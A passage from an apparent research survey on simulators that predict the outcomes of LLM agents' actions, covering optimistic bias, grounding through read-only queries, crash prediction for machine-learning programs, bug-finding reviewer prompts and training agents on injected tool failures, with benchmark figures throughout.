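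The larger gains come from tests that used a program instead of a language model as the agent. The program drew actions, prediction errors and corrections at random, at rates estimated from five real runs of GPT-4o-mini on one benchmark. Success rose from 66.8% for a strong agent without the small model to 83.8% with Hybrid-WM, and the share of invalid actions fell from 16.9% to 6.5%. But the program also set how often a correction worked, so that part of the result was largely assumed.

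The share of invalid actions is the closest measure of false predicted successes here, since an agent that picks an action the environment rejects presumably expected it to work. In the imitated runs, the small model's validity predictions alone cut the share of invalid actions from 17.0% to 8.7%, but success only rose from 64.9% to 66.0%. If the same is true of real agents, recognising impossible actions saves steps but is not enough to find the actions that complete the task.

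### Reading the environment before predicting

Past records and trained predictors describe what usually happens, so they cannot show that somebody booked Room 4 five minutes ago. A simulator can learn this only by checking the current state of the environment.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulator make up to six read-only queries, such as opening a file or looking up a record, before it predicts the result of an action. Because these queries change nothing, an agent can simulate many plans at once against a single live system. The simulator can also run short Python programs on what it finds. To predict the text of a document after an edit, for example, it can apply the edit to the real text instead of rewriting the document from memory.

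Because the simulator reads one item at a time, each result can determine what it reads next. A customer's record may name an account, the account may name a policy, and the policy may contain the exception that decides whether a refund will go through. If the simulator had to choose everything in advance, it would have to guess which account and policy to read.

Li and colleagues prove that the difference can be very large. Suppose the deciding fact is D lookups away and each lookup could lead to any of K records. A simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most D + 1 reads. One that chooses all its reads in advance needs at least

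(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D,

where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the number of bits in the deciding fact. With K = 10, D = 3, δ = 0.1 and β = 20, this means 4 reads against at least 850. The proof uses an environment built to make advance planning hard. If the agent's action already names the right record, the two methods need about the same number of reads.

In the experiments, the agent writes several complete plans inside the simulator, which also scores them. The agent then executes only the best-scoring plan in the real environment, and the benchmark checks whether it worked. The benchmarks are τ-bench, AppWorld and OfficeBench (a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email). The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded in the real environment, on some of the tasks, when it chose among 16 simulated plans.

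| Tasks | Fixed prompt, no reading | Up to six reads, all chosen in advance | Up to six reads, chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 10.5% | 68.4% | 77.2% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 6.2% | 38.0% | 53.9% |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 4.5% | 19.6% | 34.8% |

The simulator with a fixed prompt is a weak baseline because, in the published examples, its prompt left out the files and records the agent was asking about. In the first two rows, most of the gain therefore came from seeing the facts at all, with help from the Python programs, and a smaller part came from choosing what to read step by step. On AppWorld, the gain from choosing step by step grew with difficulty, from about 5 points at the easiest level to 11 at the middle one and 16 at the hardest.

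Read access also compared well with training the simulator. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B, an open model not trained as a simulator, against Qwen-AgentWorld, a version of the same model trained on recorded runs. With read access, Qwen3.5-35B led to real success rates 12 percentage points higher on average.

Even with reading, the simulator fell well short of real execution. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 93.7% of the tasks when it could try 16 plans in real copies of AppWorld, but on only 65.3% with the grounded simulator. Combining four predictions of every step raised this to 77.8%, a much larger gain than one would expect if the four predictions repeated the same errors. The errors may differ because each attempt looks up different records, but Li and colleagues did not measure this.

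With Qwen3.5-35B, the simulator that could read predicted the next observation correctly 41.1% of the time on AppWorld and 82.2% on OfficeBench, compared with 6.9% and 5.9% for the simulator with a fixed prompt. These figures do not show whether the remaining errors were optimistic.

The six published examples of errors without grounding are mostly a different kind of mistake from hallucinated success. The simulator showed an empty folder when the real one held 30 files, reported that an existing spreadsheet was missing, and returned no payments for a month that had 16, totalling $1,029. The missing spreadsheet is a false failure, and the other two errors make the environment look emptier than it is.

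An empty reply can still make a task look finished. If a user asks how much money they have sent this month, "zero" is a complete answer. If the task is to reorganise a folder and the folder looks empty, the agent has nothing to do. A grader could give such a plan a high score. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but in such cases, real records would also remove a false success. In WebShop, too, plans worked far more often in the real shop when the simulated runs started from real search results.

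A simulator that can only read would still miss some failures. A query may show that a room is free, but the system may check the user's permission to book it only when the booking arrives. A payment may fail for reasons that only the bank knows. The real environment also lacks the changes that earlier simulated steps would have made, so the simulator has to combine the records it reads with its own account of those steps. That account is wrong if the simulator reported success for a step that would have failed.

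### Learning from programs that crashed

A simulator can also learn from failures in advance. Ko and colleagues built a simulator for agents that enter machine-learning competitions by writing, running and improving programs. A run trains a model and can take a long time, so predicting its result would let the agent consider more ideas.

Ko and colleagues built their simulator, MLE-World, by training the small open model Qwen3.5-4B on 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 competition tasks. Of these programs, 40.7% finished cleanly, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% ran out of time. The researchers kept the crashes and timeouts because a simulator trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent most needs it.

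MLE-World reads the program, the list of installed packages, a description of the data and the time limit. It first predicts which type of error will occur, if any. It then predicts the terminal output, the score the program will report and whether the program will produce a file to submit.

Ko and colleagues tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks. It identified the correct outcome, meaning the exact type of error or a clean finish, for 86.4% of them. The best prompt-only model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 57.2%.

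| Real outcome | Programs | MLE-World | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean finish | 525 | 95.6% | 59.6% | 43.2% |
| Crash | 1,094 | 83.7% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
| Timeout or interruption | 81 | 61.7% | 21.0% | 24.7% |

Unlike most tests of simulators, this one gives a good indication of both kinds of error. MLE-World was wrong about 4.4% of the clean programs, which is its W. It named the wrong outcome for 17.8% of the failed programs, but some of those mistakes confused one error with another, so F is at most 17.8% and probably lower.

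DeepSeek-V4-Flash misjudged 40.4% of the clean programs, and its F is at most 43.8%. About 6% of its answers lacked the outcome field, which can explain only a small part of this. The model often predicted errors that did not occur, whereas one with a strong bias towards success would seldom reject a working program and would miss many crashes. Its mistakes therefore look more like a general weakness at predicting what long programs do than like optimism.

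MLE-World predicted failures more accurately when their causes were visible in its input. It predicted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code, even though they made up only 8.2% of the crashes in its training data. It named the error correctly for 98.3% of the programs that used an undefined name, but for only 78.3% of those with invalid values, the most common type of crash in training. Timeouts were hard to predict because the simulator had to estimate the running time from the size of the model and the data. This fits *EnvSimBench*, in which models usually recognised a failure when its cause was visible to them.

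The 17 tasks were all in the training data, which makes the test easier. Ko and colleagues also trained a version without three of the tasks and tested it on those three. It predicted the terminal output correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the familiar tasks, the figures were 77.9% and 41.1%. Most of MLE-World's advantage therefore came from experience with the particular tasks.

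### Running the programs that matter

Ko and colleagues used the predictions to decide which programs to run. At each step, the agent writes four candidate programs, MLE-World predicts their results, and a selection method picks one of the programs or builds a new one from them. A gate then determines whether the agent runs that program or continues as if the prediction were true.

The gate never runs a program that MLE-World expects to time out, and always runs one whose predicted score beats the best so far. In the remaining cases, it runs the program only if MLE-World's confidence in the type of outcome is below a threshold, which is higher for predicted crashes than for predicted successes. Programs predicted to crash ran for a median of three seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for predicted successes, so checking a predicted crash takes little time and gives the agent the exact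 error message.

The rule about the best score guards against the optimizer's curse by making the agent check the predictions that would do the most harm if they were too optimistic. Suppose the best program so far scored 0.80 in a real run, and MLE-World confidently predicts 0.90 for a program that would crash. The rule makes the agent run this program and see the crash, when it could otherwise have taken the program as its new best and spent hours improving it. If the false prediction is 0.70 instead, the gate may skip the run, but the program cannot become the agent's final entry, because only programs with real scores qualify.

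Without this rule, the confidence threshold would offer little protection against false successes. In the test on the 1,700 programs, using the threshold Ko and colleagues chose for predicted successes would have saved 99.6% of the programs' running time, but 17.8% of the predictions accepted unchecked would have given a score that was off by more than 5%.

In 12-hour trials with five selection methods, the gate cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40%. The final entries' average percentile on the competition leaderboards changed by −0.9 to +4.7 points, and most of these changes were within the range of chance. The best method, which repeatedly revises one program, reached the 55.4th percentile with 5.7 hours of running time, compared with the 45.4th percentile and 9.9 hours for the same agent without a simulator.

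Skipping runs would save some time however they were chosen. To test this, Ko and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a coin flip and kept the other rules. Over eight hours, the two versions reached almost the same percentile (47.2 with the threshold and 47.4 with the coin flip), but the threshold version used 4.5 hours of running time and the coin-flip version used 5.5.

They also examined single decisions, using 153 saved states with four candidate programs each. A program picked at random from the four produced a valid entry 26.1% of the time. Picking at random among those MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 41.9%. Running all four and keeping the one with the best real score gave 47.1%. Predictions alone therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement from running all four. The remaining prediction errors, optimistic or not, lowered the rate by about five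 percentage points.

A language model that read programs' output to compare or combine them did no better with real results than with predicted ones. When it combined the four candidates using their predicted output, the new program reached the 20.6th percentile on average. With their real output, it reached the 20.4th. As in the desktop tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a more accurate simulator would have made little difference, because the model did not make full use of accurate results.

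### Why a bonus for uncertain programs helped

MOPO, the reinforcement-learning method that subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, protects an agent that cannot test anything. Ko and colleagues did the opposite in one of their selection methods and added a bonus:

score = (predicted result − best real result) / scale + β × u.

Here u is the simulator's uncertainty about whether the program will finish cleanly, β sets the size of the bonus, and the scale is normally the size of the best real result. Suppose the best program so far scored 0.80. MLE-World predicts 0.82 for program A with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.81 for program B with an uncertainty of 0.30. Without the bonus, the formula gives A 0.025 and B about 0.013, so the agent chooses A. With β = 1, it gives A 0.045 and B about 0.31, so the agent chooses B.

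In an eight-hour test on the 17 tasks, Ko and colleagues applied the bonus only when the agent was improving a working program. The agent ran nearly every program it chose, whatever the simulator's confidence. With the bonus, its average percentile rose from 38.6 to 45.4, and it produced valid entries in 44 of 51 trials instead of 38. The standard errors of the averages are about 3.5 and 2.4 points, respectively, so the gain is promising but not certain.

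The bonus helped because the agent usually checked its choices. If the simulator overrates a program, the agent runs it, sees the real result and drops it. If the simulator underrates a program, an agent that always picks the program with the highest prediction never runs it, so it never discovers the mistake. Choosing some uncertain programs gives the agent a chance to find the underrated ones, and each wrong guess uses only one run.

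A bonus that is too large wastes runs. In a three-hour comparison, the average percentile was 41.7 with β = 0.5, 34.8 with β = 2, and 36.5 with a similar method that had no bonus.

The bonus also differs from the bias of an optimistic simulator. The designer chooses the size of the bonus, which favours predictions that the simulator marks as uncertain. A biased simulator can be just as optimistic when it is confident, and then the agent has no signal to check the prediction. The method also depends on failures having minor consequences, as most crashes do here.

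## Failure-focused experiments: training and prompting simulators to expect errors

Besides giving simulators more facts through grounding, researchers have tried to change how a model uses the facts it already has, either by telling it to look for failures or by training it on more examples of failure. Either method may simply make the model predict failure more often, which lowers F, the rate of wrongly predicted successes, but raises W, the rate of wrongly predicted failures.

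### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tested such an instruction on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software tasks whose solutions change 107 lines on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. This reviewer could read files but not run code, so it had to predict the outcome, like a simulator.

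Some reviewers made their estimate before any attempt, from the task and the existing code. Others read the finished patch (the proposed code change), and a third group was told to search the patch for bugs before estimating. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual success rates, after grouping similar estimates.

| Model | Reviewer's estimate | Overconfidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
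|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the attempt | 35 points | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After reading the patch | 39 points | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After looking for bugs | 26 points | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the attempt | 77 points | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After reading the patch | 55 points | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After looking for bugs | 40 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
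| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the attempt | 37 points | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After reading the patch | 34 points | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After looking for bugs | 20 points | 0.64 | 0.24 |

After reading the patch, Gemini's reviewers forecast a success rate of 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. Before the attempt, their forecasts averaged 99%, so almost no task could have been marked as risky.

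Reading the patch did not help the reviewers tell good patches from bad ones. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the attempt, although the differences could be due to chance. In one task, a reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer who read the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. A simulated result could have the same effect on an agent with lookahead, since it is also concrete and plausible.

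Having reviewers look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one task, a standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that added a field to a library catalogue's search, but the patch failed. The bug-finding reviewer traced the field further, saw that a later function would drop it, and gave the patch a 25% chance. This extra work raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

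When most attempts fail, lowering the estimates of success improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no problems. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the estimates fell separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
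| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The bug-finding prompt made GPT's reviewers more pessimistic about all patches. A fixed statistical adjustment of their ordinary estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. Good calibration alone is not enough here, since a reviewer that gave every patch 35% would also be well calibrated but could not choose between any two. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failing patches than for passing ones and AUROC rose, which suggests that the reviewers found real problems. But with only 100 tasks, chance could explain the difference for either model (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

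Suppose an agent has two plans. Plan A would fail but gets an estimate of 80%, and plan B would work but gets 70%. If looking for bugs lowers the estimates as it did for GPT, A drops to 68% and B to 59%, and the agent still chooses A. If it lowers them as it did for Gemini, A drops to 62% and B to 65%, and the agent chooses B.

Like any constant bias, the uniform drop can still affect whether the agent acts or asks for help. But the agent's designer could get the same result without the prompt by raising the score a plan needs before the agent acts on it.

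Kaddour and colleagues also tried the opposite adjustment, taking the higher of the estimates made before the attempt and after reading the patch. This made overconfidence worse than with either estimate alone for all three models, but for GPT and Claude it gave the highest AUROC of any method, 0.68 and 0.65. An adjustment can therefore worsen calibration while improving ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence was too high to serve as a probability but still useful for ranking.

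Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether reviewers favour their own model's work. GPT rated its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini rated its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, so self-preference is not needed to explain the optimism.

Asking several models did not remove the optimism either. Before the attempt, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

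### From adversarial testing to planning

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced adversarial simulation for agents in ToolEmu (2024), which tests agents' safety without connecting them to real tools. A language model simulates each tool from its description. The standard emulator returns a plausible reply. The adversarial emulator also receives a description of a possible harm and invents circumstances in which a careless agent would cause it. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the adversarial emulator might return two accounts with nearly the same name. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found with ToolEmu would also be failures in the real world.

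An emulator that looks for failures suits testing better than planning, because it shows what could go wrong but not how likely it is. If one plan has a 1% chance of failing and another has a 40% chance, an emulator that always finds the failure makes both look equally bad. An agent that plans with such a simulator also needs an estimate of how likely each failure is.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) looks for failures in planning itself. Six models wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a program with fixed kitchen rules executed each plan. The program counts immediate failures, in which an action is impossible, such as picking up an egg while holding a bowl. It also counts latent failures, in which every action works but the result is spoiled or unsafe, such as cutting vegetables on a board that has held raw chicken.

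In this method, the model predicts how each action would change the kitchen, checks the prediction for impossible steps and hazards, and revises the action if it finds any. The table compares this with a single review of the finished plan.

| Model | Plans without failures, no checking | After reviewing the whole plan | With a check before every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 35% | 54% |
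| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 2% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Lu, Zhang and Zhang also tested the parts of the prompt separately with GPT-5.4. When the model only predicted the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. When it only checked for hazards, latent failures halved and immediate ones hardly changed. Tracking the state was therefore not enough to identify unsafe plans, and the model had to check for hazards specifically.

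Real feedback did not solve the problem either. An agent that received the kitchen's response after every step had almost no immediate failures but 1.98 latent ones per plan, because mistakes such as contaminating a cutting board produce no error message.

The prompt named the two kinds of failure that the program counts, so the gain could be smaller where the kinds of failure aren't known in advance. The same model wrote and checked the plan. The two weakest models did not produce more complete plans, although they made somewhat fewer errors per plan.

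### Simulators that check each call before replying

Another way to make a simulator expect errors is to have it decide whether a call works before it writes the reply. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye et al., 2025) does this for more than 73,000 invented tools, each with its own list of error messages. A program checks that a call names an existing tool and has the required arguments. A language model then checks whether the arguments are consistent with each other and with a record of the current state. Only a call that passes both checks gets a normal reply, so a request for a seat on a full flight should return an error.

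Castellani and colleagues compared the simulator with ordinary programs on 161 calls to tools from ACEBench, another benchmark, and 151 replies matched. Most mismatches came from the order of the checks, such as whether the tool checks the login or the arguments first. As in *EnvSimBench*, the simulator was given the state, so the result provides little evidence about failures with hidden causes.

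*Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt. The model checks the call for faults and, if it finds none, simulates a realistic result. This makes little allowance for a valid call failing because a service is down. The prompt also states the user's goal, one of the suspected causes of optimism.

Removing the user's goal lowered the trained agent's score on multi-turn tasks from 46.4 to 43.0. But Tang and colleagues removed it from the simulated user and the grader as well, so the experiment does not show how removing it affected the tools' replies. Another model rated 100 simulated runs on six aspects, and the tool replies scored lowest, at 3.77 out of 5.

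Both systems change the predictor, but only to produce practice material for agents. The agents learn to handle the errors they encounter but are not asked to predict them.

### Training agents on injected failures

Other researchers leave the simulator unchanged and train the agent to handle tool failures. This cannot lower F, but it can limit the damage after the agent acts on a false prediction of success.

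In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors such as timeouts and malformed replies into recorded runs from ToolBench and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each. They trained four open models on more than 50,000 of the resulting runs. At run time, the agent can also look up the most similar of about 55 stored errors and follow the advice attached to it. The table shows the share of tool failures after which the agent wrongly treated the task as successful.

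| Model | Before training | After training | After training, with stored advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 43% | 31% | 5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 40% | 27% | 11% |

Training and stored advice both helped. However, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools during the test and graded the results, so the trained agents may have partly learned what GPT-5 considers a good recovery.

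*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) tests a similar ability with errors that models did not see in training. It alters 199 tool-calling tasks in 22 ways. In six of the alterations, the agent's first call always returns an error such as a timeout, and the agent gets credit if it then calls the right tool correctly. Accuracy across 21 models fell by about 30 points.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks with alterations chosen at random from the other 16, such as misspelled requests and misleading tool names. Tool errors lowered this model's score by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 points for the same model trained on unaltered tasks. The two had the same accuracy on unaltered tasks. The gain came mostly from the agent giving up less often. Failed cases in which it gave up without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, while those in which it made a wrong second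 call rose from 428 to about 462.

Retrying is not always the right response. One of the injected errors is a permission refusal, and PALADIN's stored advice is to stop and report it, because retrying will not change the permissions. An agent that learns to retry after every error would be optimistic in a new way, since it would treat permanent failures as temporary.

Misleading information about cost and speed caused the largest losses, about 40 points. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description gave a higher cost. Training on such cases raised the small model's accuracy on them only from 18.8% to 30.3%.

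### Filling gaps in the training data

Injecting failures adds one kind of missing experience. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue more generally that simulators invent results mainly in situations that were rare in their training data. Their simulator predicts video for 200 control tasks, including arcade games and robot arms, and its errors were concentrated at the edges of what the training data covered.

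In one kind of error, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. Of the kinds of error, this is the closest to falsely predicting success, because a bad action gets nearly the same predicted future as a good one. Hansen and Wang measure it by dividing the simulator's error when given the wrong actions by its error when given the right ones. A ratio near 1 means the action has almost no effect on the prediction.

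The 20 tasks with the most footage supplied 26% of the training frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often. Training the part of the simulator that predicts change on this balanced data raised the ratio by 0.27, while the same amount of extra training with the usual sampling raised it by only 0.02.

For ten new tasks, the simulator simulated several action sequences, and the program executed the one with the strongest warning signal and added the recorded result to the training data. The signal measures how much a predicted image changes when the simulator decodes it and encodes it again. With 50 recorded runs per task, planning with the simulator scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.276 without new data and 0.362 with runs by experts. Recording random actions lowered the score to 0.228, so more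 data alone was not enough.

On recorded sequences, the warning signals had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the real prediction error. Such signals may work less well on plans that an agent has searched for. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes planners that tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. A longer search could end in a plan that the simulator rated highly but that failed in the real environment, even when an earlier round had solved the problem. None of the scores tested reliably separated the failing plans from the successful ones. This would be expected if the search favours errors that the simulator cannot detect, although the two papers used different simulators.

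Better coverage can correct both false successes and false failures, and Hansen and Wang do not separate the two. The grid-world simulator whose training data rarely showed a key being picked up became too pessimistic. More varied training data also does not necessarily contain more failures. The ScienceWorld simulator trained on runs from four agents became more optimistic, possibly because those runs contained more successes.

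### The cost of expecting failure

A model that looks for failures may reject actions that would work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. They asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to explain their answer, and with the most detailed, they also had to correct the program if the answer was no. The more detailed prompts led the models to reject correct programs more often.

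Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's correction on tests. If the original already passes, the model's objection to it was probably mistaken. An agent could check its own doubts the same way wherever it can test an action safely.

Whether lowering success estimates makes them more accurate depends on how often actions work. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, most patches failed, so a lower estimate was usually closer to the truth. If 90% of patches worked and the reviewer's average estimate were 85%, lowering every estimate by 12 points would leave the average 17 points too low instead of 5.

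Models can also be too pessimistic without being told to find faults. Kaddour and colleagues had reviewers read the records of unfinished runs and estimate the chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate of 27%. The estimates fell about as much for runs that later succeeded as for runs that failed, so the drop was almost useless for predicting the outcome. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, but in their study the agent doing the task estimated its own chances.

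Injected failures can cause the same problem if they are much more common in training than in use. Suppose 5% of real calls fail, making success 19 times as likely as failure, but half of the training calls fail. If a call shows a warning sign that is four times as common in failing calls as in successful ones, its real odds of success are 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. A simulator that has learned the training failure rate puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and predicts failure even though such calls usually succeed. A designer who knows both failure rates can correct this by multiplying the simulator's odds of success by 19, but the real rate is often unknown for an unfamiliar service. MLE-World's crashes carry less of this risk because they came from programs that agents had written and run.

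The studies differ in whether their results reveal this cost.

| Study | What it changes | What the results show about actions that work |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Reviewer's prompt | Estimates for working patches fell by 5 to 11 points |
| Jin and Chen | Reviewer's prompt | Models rejected more correct programs |
| Lu and colleagues (cooking plans) | Planner's prompt | Only failures in finished plans, not workable actions rejected along the way |
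| Castellani and colleagues | Simulator | About 2% of replies were wrong for valid calls with known answers |
| Tang and colleagues | Simulator | Only a general score for the quality of replies |
| Hansen and Wang | Simulator's training data | Errors in both directions counted together |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Agent | Main results combine tasks with and without injected failures |
| Zhou and colleagues (altered tool calls) | Agent | Accuracy on unaltered tasks did not change |

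A training reward can also avoid favouring either kind of error. Hathidara, who trained an agent to state its confidence at every step, used

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the real chance of success is 30%, an agent that always states 90% earns 0.43 on average and one that always states 0% earns 0.70. Stating 30% earns 0.79, the highest possible average, so the agent gains nothing by being more pessimistic than the evidence supports.

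After the agent was trained on recorded runs, its confidence distinguished steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones with an AUROC of 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better in ALFWorld (0.79) and TextWorld (0.86) but worse in WebShop (0.80).
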